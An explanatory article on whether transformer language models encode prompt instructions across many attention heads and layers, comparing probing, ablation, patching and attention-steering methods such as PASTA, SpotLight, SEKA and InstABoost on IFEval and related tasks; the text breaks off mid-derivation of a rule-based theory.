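# Whether transformers encode instructions across many heads and layers, and what that means for steering them

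## Attention heads, layers and what "distributed" can mean

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. People direct these models mainly by writing instructions in the prompt. An instruction such as "Answer in JSON" (JSON is a text format of braces, quoted labels and values) has to change the calculation that picks each token of the reply, even when pages of other text separate the instruction from the reply.

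An instruction might influence a model's output through a few components or through many. The difference matters for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal calculations while it runs, because whoever steers has to choose where to intervene. "Distributed" is the usual word for the many-component case, but it covers several different claims, and no single experiment tests them all.

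### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a prompt opens with "Answer in JSON", continues with a 300-word biography of Marie Curie and ends with "When was she born?" A good reply would be {"born": 1867}.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying its contents by learned matrices, and writes to the stream by adding its output back in.

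Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. The heads move information between positions. At position $i$, head $h$ computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream there; for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Then

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad r_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

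The product $q_i\cdot k_j$ measures how well two positions match. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. The left-hand formula, a softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's result $r_i^h$ is the weighted average of the values. The original transformer paired an encoder with a decoder, but GPT-like models are decoder-only. They keep a single stack in which no position can draw on later ones, so the sums stop at $i$.

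The model predicts the first token of the reply from the residual stream at the question mark. A head at that position might place 0.12 of its attention weight on the instruction span, "Answer in JSON," and 0.88 on everything else. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) compute the share on the instruction span, called the head's instruction attention mass, at each position during generation.

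A layer has several heads, eight in the original design. Vaswani and colleagues lay the heads' results end to end and multiply the long vector by one output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives an identical sum:

$$[\,r_i^1,\dots,r_i^H\,]\,W_O=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i^h\,W_O^h,\qquad x_i^{\text{mid}}=x_i+\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i^h\,W_O^h .$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream before the heads act and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after each head has added its output to the same vector. The feed-forward network then takes $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ as input, passes it through two matrices with a non-linear function between them, and adds the result to the stream. It works on each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from the instruction span, but it can transform what the heads have added, for instance by combining "JSON" with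 "start of the reply" to make an opening brace more likely.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the question mark into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model outputs the opening brace, it is added to the text and the procedure runs again for the next token.

Every component adds to the stream, so the logit of the brace is a sum with one term per head and one per feed-forward network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It captures only direct contributions, but a head can also matter by changing what later components compute. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the additive picture as an approximation because it leaves out normalisation, the rescaling between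 components.

The instruction can reach the question mark by more than one route. A head there can attend to the instruction span directly. Alternatively, a head in an early layer can copy the instruction into the residual streams of the biography tokens, and a head in a later layer can collect it from them. On that indirect route, the instruction attention mass at the question mark could be close to zero even though the instruction still governs the reply. This route requires "Answer in JSON" to come before the biography, because biography tokens can't carry an instruction that comes after them. Attention mass can also overstate the instruction's influence, because a large weight on a small value vector has little effect, as Ferrando and colleagues note of attention weights in general.

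### Tools for reading and changing a model

A site is the head, layer or set of them at which a researcher intervenes. Five tools recur in this field.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, the vectors the model computes as it processes text. For example, researchers could collect residual stream activations from many prompts, half of which ask for JSON, train a probe on some of them, and test whether it can identify the JSON requests among the rest.

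Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Researchers either set the contribution to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. The average is often safer because a zero can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising copies an activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it, and tests whether the site is necessary. Denoising does the reverse, and tests whether the site is sufficient. The second prompt determines which sites the experiment can find. For example, patching between "Answer in JSON" and "Answer in prose" finds sites that distinguish the two formats, but misses sites that only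 register some instruction about format. Heads are also not always fully separate, because in some models several heads share keys and values. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this problem by patching each head's own result, $r_i^h$ above, before the output matrix acts on it.

Attention steering changes the attention weights during generation to give chosen tokens more influence. It can act on every head, as Venkateswaran and Contractor's method does, or only on heads selected in earlier tests. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations, usually to the residual stream. One common method takes the average activation on prompts with some property, subtracts the average on prompts without it, and adds a multiple of the difference.

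### Four claims and three heads

*Presence* is the claim that one can read the instruction from activations in many places. *Use* is the claim that many components each carry part of the instruction's effect on the output. *Redundancy* is the claim that different subsets of components each suffice for the effect. *Control* is the claim that intervening at many sites changes behaviour more effectively than intervening at one. These four senses differ from the older term "distributed representation", which, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, means that one feature spreads over many neurons of a single vector. An instruction could be distributed in that older sense and still pass through one head.

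A toy case, which extends an example of Heimersheim and Nanda's, shows how some of the four claims can hold while others fail. Heads A, B and C each add some amount of "JSON signal" to the residual stream at the question mark, with A in an earlier layer than B and C. The model opens its reply with a brace if the signal that later layers pick up reaches a threshold. Without the instruction, all three heads write 0. The table gives four ways to wire them. "Restoring" a head, also called denoising, means inserting its output from a run with the instruction into a run without it.

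| Wiring | A probe finds the instruction in | Removing one head stops the JSON if it is | Restoring one head brings JSON back if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head writes 1; later layers read only A's output; threshold 1 | A, B and C | A | A |
| Each head writes 1; threshold 3 | A, B and C | any of them | none of them |
| Each head writes 1; threshold 1 | A, B and C | none of them | any of them |
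| A writes 1; given the instruction, B and C each write 1 only if A has written nothing; threshold 1 | A | none of them | A |

When heads A, B and C all encode the instruction but later layers read only A's output, B and C have no effect on the reply, can't substitute for A, and can't be used to steer the model. This can happen in a real transformer because heads can write to separate subspaces of the residual stream.

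With a threshold of 3 and equal contributions, all three heads are needed, so there is no redundancy. The backup wiring in the last row is redundant, although only A contributes in an ordinary run. B or C could replace A if it were removed, a pattern related to what researchers call self-repair. A probe on B or C would find nothing until somebody removed A.

Use can be distributed across heads even when presence is not, though the example is a little more contrived. Suppose head A encodes only that the reply needs structure, head B that it needs braces, and head C that it needs quoted labels, and that only JSON needs all three. Each head then carries part of the effect, but a probe on one head cannot tell JSON from another format that shares the feature that head encodes.

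Whether steering a single site is enough depends on the steering method as well as on how the model distributes its use of the instruction. Suppose the threshold is still 3 and each head writes a signal equal to twice its attention mass on the instruction, so that a mass of 0.5 gives a signal of 1. On a long prompt, each head's mass falls to 0.2, the signals total 1.2, and the model doesn't follow the instruction. Attention steering at A alone can raise A's mass to at most 1, which gives a total of 2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.8. This is still below the threshold, and A no longer copies anything from the biography. Raising all three heads to 0.5 reaches the threshold. Activation steering isn't limited by attention mass, so adding a vector worth 1.8 at a single site also reaches it, even though use of the instruction is spread over every head.

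The reverse inference also fails, because steering all three heads can beat steering A alone even when only A carried the instruction before the intervention. B and C might put almost no weight on the instruction in ordinary runs and still copy it once a steering method forces their attention there. Successful steering across several heads doesn't show that the heads are redundant, either. With the threshold at 3, steering attention at all three heads succeeds on the long prompt and steering any single head fails. Yet on a short prompt, where each head writes 1 unaided, removing any one head leaves the total below the threshold.

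It also matters whether the aim is to produce a behaviour or to stop it. If any one of the three heads is enough to produce JSON, restoring one switches it on and restoring the others adds nothing, but switching it off requires silencing all three. If the model needs all three heads, silencing one stops the JSON but restoring one doesn't start it, so a site that works well for suppressing a behaviour may be a poor place to induce it.

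Probes can only test whether information is present in a model. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. A flexible probe may even learn the task itself rather than detect information already in the model, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on scrambled labels.

Ablation and patching test whether the model uses a head, but the table shows their limits. Removing heads one at a time misses every head when any one of them suffices, and restoring them one at a time misses every head when the model needs them all. To detect redundancy, the experimenter has to remove heads in groups and compare the damage with that of single removals, or keep one subset at a time and see whether the behaviour survives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives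 redundant circuits as one reason why patching alone can mislead, and recommends adding ablation, new families of prompts and patches to unrelated states. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a control of the last kind, patching an equal number of random heads from outside the suspected set.

The only direct test of control is to steer the model at one head, at one layer and at every layer, using the same prompts and the same tool, and compare the results. The interventions must also be comparable in strength, or steering at many sites may work better only because the intervention is stronger.

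### Stated instructions, demonstrations and IFEval

A user can also get JSON without asking for it by placing a few worked examples before the Curie question, each with a biography, a question and a JSON answer. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) treats such demonstrations and stated instructions as the two main ways of prompting a task, and compares them using function vectors. These are sums of average head outputs that can make a model do a task. A prompt with only demonstrations has no instruction span, so instruction attention mass has no obvious meaning for it. A head could also produce the right format by copying braces from the earlier answers, even if nothing in the model represents a request for JSON. Evidence from demonstrations therefore only suggests hypotheses about stated instructions.

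IFEval is a common benchmark for how well models follow stated instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas or a reply entirely in JSON. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 305 prompts contain one instruction, 179 contain two and 57 contain three, for a total of 834 instructions. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reply obeys every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions obeyed. A reply that obeys one of a prompt's two instructions scores zero at the prompt level and a half at the instruction level.

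Each measure has a strict and a loose version. If the model writes "Sure, here it is:" on a line above its JSON, the strict check fails the reply. The loose check tries again after deleting the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold type, and passes it. The loose check can also wrongly pass a reply that exceeds a word limit, if deleting the first line brings it within the limit.

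IFEval checks the form of a reply, not its accuracy, so valid JSON that gave Curie's birth year as 1900 would pass. Under the classification in *LIFT* (2026), a more recent benchmark, IFEval's constraints are also global, meaning they apply to the whole response. In the toy case, the instruction therefore has to keep affecting the output from the opening brace to the final one.

A high score can partly reflect practice on the 25 instruction types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new types, on which models scored lower, and concluded that most models overfit to the old ones. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts. Its score fell by 18.3% when a prompt counted only if the model passed ten close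 variants of it, which changed the wording, added a request or slightly altered a constraint.

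## Steering attention at one head, one layer or everywhere

Two groups of researchers have tested control directly by steering attention. Each used the same steering method and set of prompts to compare steering single heads, whole layers and every head in the model. Both found that steering a single head or layer gave erratic results. Steering every head made the model worse in the 2023 experiments but gave the best scores in the 2025 ones.

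### PASTA: a selected set of heads

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach). The user marks part of the prompt, such as the instruction. At each steered head, PASTA takes the attention weights the head has already computed, multiplies the weight on every unmarked token by a small number $\alpha$, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If $G$ is the set of marked tokens,

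$$a'_{ij}=\begin{cases}a_{ij}/C_i & j\in G\\ \alpha\,a_{ij}/C_i & j\notin G\end{cases}\qquad C_i=\sum_{j\in G}a_{ij}+\alpha\sum_{j\notin G}a_{ij}.$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. In the Marie Curie prompt, a head with an instruction attention mass of 0.12 puts the other 0.88 on the biography and the question. PASTA shrinks that 0.88 to 0.0088, so $C_i$ is 0.12 + 0.0088, or 0.1288. The new instruction attention mass is 0.12/0.1288, or 0.93, which leaves 0.07 for the biography and the question. Tokens within each group keep their relative weights, so a head that attended more to "JSON" than to "in" still does.

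Zhang and colleagues chose which heads to steer by head profiling. They drew 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, steered one head at a time, and scored the model on each task. This gave four rankings of all the heads, and PASTA steers the heads in the top $k$ of every ranking. LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. With $k$ at 400, the four lists shared 53 heads. Unrelated rankings would share about 24, so some heads do tend to help on several tasks. The overlap was closer to chance in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, where four lists of 300 shared 111 heads and unrelated rankings would share about 90.

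Only two of the four tasks involve a stated instruction. In one, the model is asked to read a short biography and give the person's occupation in JSON. In the other, it is asked to rewrite the biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she". In the remaining two tasks, the highlighted text is a fact in the prompt. LLaMA-7B and GPT-J are base models, trained to continue text and not specifically to follow instructions.

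On the JSON task, LLaMA-7B without steering produced valid JSON for 60.0% of prompts. Steering the 53 selected heads raised this format accuracy to 96.6%. It also raised the share of replies that were valid JSON and named the right occupation from 54.9% to 85.1%. Putting three worked examples in the prompt gave a format accuracy of 84.9%, while surrounding the instruction with asterisks lowered it from 60.0% to 18.6%.

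The prompt included an empty JSON template, so steering the heads might just have helped the model copy it. But the gain was still large with a shorter instruction that had no template, from 36.0% to 87.4%. There was also a gain when the instruction came before the biography, from 57.9% to 97.1%.

Format and content did not always improve together. In GPT-J, steering raised format accuracy from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share of replies with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. A head that puts most of its attention weight on the instruction has little left for the biography, which contains the occupation.

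Zhang and colleagues then compared steering the selected heads in LLaMA-7B with steering a single head, a whole layer or every head. The results for single heads and layers varied widely depending on which one they steered. The model scored lower with all 1,024 heads steered than with none. The researchers suggest that steering everywhere amplifies the instruction at the expense of other information the model needs. As they added heads to the selected set, format accuracy improved at first, but the content of the replies later got worse. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

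This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters for control, but much weaker evidence that 53 heads carry the instruction in an ordinary run. Heads that normally don't attend to the instruction, like B and C in the toy case, can still help once PASTA forces them to. The comparison also lacks a random set of 53 heads, so part of the gain over steering everywhere could come from steering fewer heads, regardless of which ones.

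Another test suggests that the useful heads depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues steered Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, at heads they had chosen by profiling the original LLaMA-7B. Steering the heads that had helped on all four tasks barely changed Vicuna's format accuracy, from 65.4% to 66.1%. Steering the heads that had ranked highest on just the JSON task raised it to 90.5%.

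### SpotLight: every head in every layer

Venkateswaran and Contractor, whose paper appeared at the EACL conference in 2026, call their method SpotLight. It needs no profiling, because it acts on all heads. The user marks the instruction span and sets a target mass $t$, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. At every head and every position, SpotLight measures the current instruction attention mass $m$. If $m$ is already at or above the target, it does nothing. Otherwise it adds the same bias $b$ to the score of each instruction token before the softmax:

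$$b=\log\frac{t}{m}.$$

The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding $\log(t/m)$ multiplies the weight of each instruction token by $t/m$ before normalisation. The instruction's share of the total then goes from $m$ to $t$, while everything else still adds up to $1-m$. After normalisation the new mass is

$$m'=\frac{t}{1+t-m}.$$

A head with a mass of 0.02 gets a factor of 5, which brings its mass to 0.1/1.08, or 0.093. The result always falls slightly short of the target, but with $t=0.1$ it's never below 0.091. The head with a mass of 0.12 in the Curie example is already above the target, so SpotLight doesn't change it, whereas PASTA would raise it to 0.93.

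The main test was IFEval. Its prompts often mix the task and its constraints in the same passage, which makes the span to emphasise hard to mark. Venkateswaran and Contractor therefore used another model, Mixtral-8x22B, to rewrite each prompt with the task first and a list of constraints after it. They applied both SpotLight and PASTA to that list. For PASTA, they kept $\alpha$ at 0.01 and steered 75 heads in every model. All seven models were instruction-tuned. The table gives prompt-level accuracy under the loose check.

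| Model | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

On IFEval, SpotLight raised scores by 5 to 11 percentage points. PASTA raised them by 3 at most and lowered Mistral 7B's score by 3, though it had gained nearly 37 points on the JSON task. One likely reason is that IFEval has 25 types of instruction, and a fixed set of heads that suits one type may not suit the others. The scores without steering are oddly low and hardly rise with model size, with Llama 3.1 70B only 3 points ahead of the 8B version. The rewriting may have made the prompts harder, so these scores are better compared with each other than with IFEval scores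 from elsewhere.

SpotLight also raised scores on harder versions of the benchmark. With ten instructions in each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B followed all of them 16% of the time without steering, 17% with PASTA and 23% with SpotLight. In five-turn conversations with the instructions given only at the start, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average across the seven models, and SpotLight cut the fall to 9.3%. A simpler remedy is to repeat the instructions at every turn. This reduced the fall from about 20% to about 5% in the unsteered models on which Venkateswaran and Contractor tried it, but SpotLight without repetition still scored higher.

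Extra attention doesn't help with every kind of instruction. On ComplexBench, which combines constraints of several kinds, SpotLight helped most with the structure of the reply, such as templates and punctuation, and didn't help with requests to be helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor think these requests depend more on the model's abilities. If so, the model already has the instruction but has trouble carrying it out.

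### The sweep over heads and layers

To test whether SpotLight needs to steer every head in every layer, Venkateswaran and Contractor applied it to parts of Llama 3.1 8B and ran IFEval again. They steered one head in one layer, all the heads in one layer, and one head in every layer (head 7 of layer 1, head 7 of layer 2 and so on). Steering a single layer, whether one head or all of them, gave scores that varied a lot and often fell below the unsteered model's. Steering one head in every layer beat the unsteered model, and full SpotLight scored highest.

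The plot for Llama 3.1 8B seems to show instruction-level scores, which are 0.55 without steering and 0.62 with SpotLight. Its vertical axis runs from 0.50 to 0.62, which leaves out the prompt-level score of 0.42. If the plot does use the instruction-level measure and includes every run, steering in the worst place lowered the score by about 5 points, and the best and worst places differ by about 12.

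Some of the scatter is probably chance. A small disturbance can change the rest of a reply, and the new reply may pass or fail a check for reasons unrelated to the head. If steering flipped the outcome of one instruction in ten at random, scores over IFEval's 834 instructions would vary around the unsteered score with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Among a thousand such runs, the best and worst would be 3 or 4 points from the unsteered score. A 2-point gain from steering a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head matters, unless the gain repeats on new prompts.

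In their appendix, Venkateswaran and Contractor repeat the sweep on IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and report the same ordering. They write that steering at one head or one layer "frequently" performs worse than no steering on Llama, and that performance on Granite is below the unsteered model "in most cases". They don't name the conditions the Granite sentence covers, but it directly follows the statement that steering one head in every layer beats the unsteered model, so the only consistent reading is that it refers to single heads and single layers. On that reading, Granite is somewhat stronger evidence against steering at a single head or layer.

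The most informative comparison in the sweep is between steering the same head number in every layer and steering every head in one layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so both conditions steer 32 heads. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so their order makes no difference, and head 7 in one layer has no special relation to head 7 in the next. Steering the same head number in every layer therefore amounts to steering one more or less arbitrary head per layer. These sets still beat the unsteered model, while sets of the same size within one layer often did worse than it. For this method, spreading the steering across layers seems to matter more than the number of heads steered.

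There are at least two possible reasons. Steering at many depths may let later layers build on what earlier ones have copied. Alternatively, changing one head per layer leaves the other 31 working normally, while changing a whole layer disturbs everything that layer copies. Steering 32 random heads spread over 4 or 8 layers, as well as over 1 and 32, would help separate the two explanations.

### Why the sweep is evidence about control

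Venkateswaran and Contractor infer from the sweep that "information about the instructions is encoded across the model", and that steering at an isolated point may not be enough to exploit it. They are claiming that the information is present throughout the model, and suggesting that the model uses it. The experiment changed attention at chosen heads and scored the replies, so it tested whether steering those heads controls the output, but did not measure whether the information is present or used there.

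SpotLight's rule makes the gap wider than it would be for other methods. It adds no bias to a head whose attention mass on the instruction is above 0.1, and it makes the largest changes to heads that normally attend to the instruction least. Suppose a single head carried the whole instruction and always kept a mass of 0.4 on it. Steering only that head would give the same score as not steering at all, so the most important head in the model would look like a useless place to steer.

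As in the toy case, steering everywhere can work best even when the instruction passes through only a few heads. Suppose one late head collects the instruction from the residual streams of earlier tokens. Raising attention to the instruction in earlier layers adds more of it to those streams, but removing the late head would still break the behaviour.

The sweep also averages its score over all 25 types of instruction in IFEval, so instructions could look spread across the model even if each type depended on its own small set of heads. In that case, steering any one head would help with one type, do nothing for most and perhaps harm a few. The average would stay close to the unsteered score or fall below it, and only steering everywhere would reach all 25 types at once. The Vicuna result fits this explanation, since steering heads chosen for JSON alone worked far better on JSON than steering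 heads chosen for four tasks together. Scoring each instruction type separately in the same runs could test this.

Venkateswaran and Contractor support their inference by citing *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* by Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), a paper on identifying heads for long contexts, but don't say which of its results they rely on. Their own evidence is the sweep, which supports the narrower claim that, in two models of 8 billion parameters, mildly increasing attention to the instruction improves compliance with IFEval more reliably at many depths than at one.

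PASTA's sweep also tests control. PASTA steers each head much more strongly than SpotLight does, which may be enough to explain why their results for steering every head differ, even if the models encode instructions in the same way.

### Editing keys instead of attention weights

PASTA changes attention weights after the model has computed them, so it needs the full table of weights between positions. Software such as FlashAttention saves memory by never storing that table. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduce SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), which edits the key vectors of the highlighted tokens before the model compares them with any query, so it doesn't need that table.

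SEKA first has to learn which directions in a key vector go with relevance. Li and colleagues generated short made-up sentences, such as "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." They gave the model each sentence in three forms: alone, after a question that it answers, and after an unrelated question. At each head they recorded the key vectors of the answer tokens, here "capital". They then computed how the keys from the sentence alone vary together with the keys from the sentence after the relevant question, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the two are most strongly related. The matrix $P^+$ projects a key onto those directions. A second matrix, $P^-$, comes from the unrelated questions and uses the directions with the weakest relation. During generation, the key of each highlighted token becomes

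$$k_j'=k_j+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+P^+k_j+g^-P^-k_j\right),$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength. The attention score from position $i$ changes by $q_i\cdot(k_j'-k_j)/\sqrt{d_h}$. This usually serves to raise attention to the token, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If the query points away from the amplified part of the key, the score goes down. On the pronoun task, the best setting that Li and colleagues found for Gemma-3-12B had a $g^+$ of −0.5, so SEKA was shrinking the very directions it was designed to amplify.

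Heads also differ in how much the question changes their recorded keys. For each head, Li and colleagues measured the average distance between an answer token's key after a relevant question and the same token's key after an unrelated one. In four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the distances were small in the early layers and larger in the middle and late layers, though a number of heads in those later layers also had small distances. Because the question came before the sentence, the shift means that the model had already carried something about the question into the sentence's tokens. This is evidence that information about the question is present indirectly, through those tokens, in many heads but not all.

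However, it concerns questions, and an instruction about format may leave different traces. The measure also doesn't divide the distance by the length of the keys, so a head with long key vectors can look more sensitive than it is.

SEKA steers only the heads whose distance exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues compared it with PASTA on three of PASTA's four tasks, dropping the JSON task because current models perform it almost perfectly. The sweep on LLaMA-7B therefore describes a difficulty that newer models no longer have. Of the three remaining tasks, only the pronoun task has a stated instruction. Reviewers of PASTA had pointed out that the pronoun task's original score counts an empty reply as a success, because it contains no "he" or "she". PASTA's reported gain on that task, from 71.8% to 96.4% in LLaMA-7B, is therefore hard to interpret. Li and colleagues replaced the score with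 one that multiplies the share of pronouns changed by the share of other words kept, so an empty reply gets zero.

Li and colleagues ran PASTA with its original head search and with two sets of heads based on their own key distances. They measured those distances for key-value heads, each shared by several attention heads in these models, so they adapted the selection to PASTA in two ways. The table gives the new pronoun score out of 100. AdaSEKA, a variant of SEKA, learns projections from four datasets and mixes them according to the query at the prompt's last token.

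| Model | No steering | PASTA, original search | PASTA, SEKA's key-value heads | PASTA, transformed heads | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.1 | 47.2 | 55.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.0 | 82.3 | 62.9 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.4 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.3 | 16.1 | 67.4 | 21.9 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.9 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

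PASTA with its original search scored below the unsteered model in all five cases, and only three of the fifteen PASTA results beat the unsteered model. On Qwen3-4B, the choice of heads changed the score by almost 50 points, with the same steering formula and prompts. The best of the three head sets on Qwen3-4B was the worst on Qwen3-14B.

The new pronoun score is probably part of the reason, since it penalises a model that loses the biography while following the instruction, a problem GPT-J already had with JSON. A faulty copy of PASTA is unlikely to be the cause. With the original search, the copy raised Qwen3-4B from 45.0% to 97.2% on CounterFact, where the model has to use a new fact in the prompt instead of what it learned in training.

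SEKA and AdaSEKA beat the unsteered model on the pronoun task in every case, although the three Qwen3 models had little room to improve. The large gain is on Gemma-3-4B, which often failed the task without steering. SEKA scores slightly below PASTA with its best set of heads on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and clearly above it on the other three models. On CounterFact, SEKA beats PASTA on all five models, by about 2 points on Qwen3-4B and by 22 on Qwen3-14B.

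Li and colleagues also report something close to a test of steering everywhere. They replaced the learned projections with random ones, first at the selected heads and then at every head. On the pronoun task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4 with random projections at the selected heads and 42.0 with them at every head. The drop was smaller on Qwen3-8B (98.1 to 80.5) and Qwen3-14B (96.3 to 88.6), and on Gemma-3-12B the score rose from 47.3 to 55.6. In the Qwen3 models, pushing keys in arbitrary directions does more damage at every head than at the selected ones, as one would expect of almost any disturbance. The comparison doesn't include learned projections at every head, which is the condition that would bear on the dispute between PASTA and SpotLight.

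## How the strength of steering changes the comparison

Steering every head lowered LLaMA-7B's score on the JSON task, yet it gave Llama 3.1 8B its best score on IFEval. The two experiments steered with very different strengths. PASTA multiplies the weight on the instruction by 100 relative to the rest of the prompt, however much attention the head already gives it. SpotLight only raises the instruction's share of a head's attention to about a tenth. A third method, InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting), also steers every head, but with a constant multiplier that the user chooses. Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues compared all three on the same model in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) and proposed a theory of why boosting every head can work.

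### Three methods as changes to attention scores

InstABoost multiplies the weight on each instruction token by a constant $M$, at every head in every layer, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is the same as adding $B=\log M$ to the instruction tokens' scores before the softmax. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, point out that this equivalence holds for attention steering in general. PASTA shrinks the other tokens instead, but only the ratio matters, so its $\alpha$ of 0.01 amounts to a multiplier of 100. If $m$ is a head's instruction attention mass and $t$ is SpotLight's target, the three methods add these biases to the instruction tokens' scores:

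$$b_{\text{PASTA}}=\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\approx 4.6,\qquad b_{\text{SpotLight}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{t}{m}\right),\qquad b_{\text{InstABoost}}=\log M .$$

Whatever the bias $b$, the new mass is

$$m'=\frac{e^{b}m}{1+(e^{b}-1)\,m}.$$

Rescaling also divides the weight on every other token by the denominator. Suppose a head puts 0.05 of its attention on the instruction. PASTA raises the 0.05 to 5 before rescaling, which gives 5/(5 + 0.95), or 0.84. SpotLight with a target of 0.1 doubles it, which gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or 0.095. InstABoost with $M=5$ gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.95), or 0.21. The table shows the same calculation for a head that almost ignores the instruction and for one that attends to it strongly.

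| Mass before steering | PASTA, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | SpotLight, $t$ = 0.1 | InstABoost, $M$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

SpotLight limits the resulting attention mass on the instruction but not the bias it applies, so it can strongly steer heads that place little attention there. At a mass of 0.001, it uses the same multiplier as PASTA, and below that it uses a larger one. For a head with a mass of 0.0001, SpotLight uses a multiplier of 1,000 and raises the mass to 0.091, while PASTA raises it only to 0.01.

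InstABoost does nearly the opposite. It hardly changes a head that puts almost no attention on the instruction, and with a multiplier of 5 it shifts the most attention in heads that already put around 0.3 of theirs there. Although it is applied to every head, it works like a soft form of head selection, because how much each head changes depends on the model's original attention. "Steering all heads" therefore means something different for each method. SpotLight brings in heads that weren't attending to the instruction, InstABoost amplifies those that were, and PASTA does a good deal of both.

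In one of SpotLight's tests, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that scaling the weights after the softmax gave lower scores than adding the bias before it, and did much worse as the target rose. They suggest that scaling disrupts the structure of the attention distribution. But because of the equivalence, multiplying by the same factor and then rescaling would give the same weights as adding the bias, so the two versions must have used different factors, or one of them left out the rescaling.

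### Instructions as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues base their theory on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework by Anton Xue and colleagues that treats a prompt as a list of if–then rules. The model keeps a list, called the state, of the facts that hold so far. A rule applies when the state contains all its conditions. In the Curie prompt, the instruction might supply the rule "if the reply is starting, open a brace", and the biography might supply the rule "if the question asks for her year of birth, the year is 1867".

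At each step, the model attends to the rules that apply and adds their conclusions to the state. It then rounds the result, so that a fact with a value of 2/3 or more counts as true and one with a value of 1/3 or less counts as false. Suppose $n$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply. With a bias of $B$ on the instruction rules, the state $s$ becomes

$$\tilde s=s+\frac{\mu e^{B}}{D}\sum_{\text{instruction}}\beta_i+\frac{\mu}{D}\sum_{\text{other}}\beta_j+\varepsilon,\qquad D=n e^{B}+k .$$

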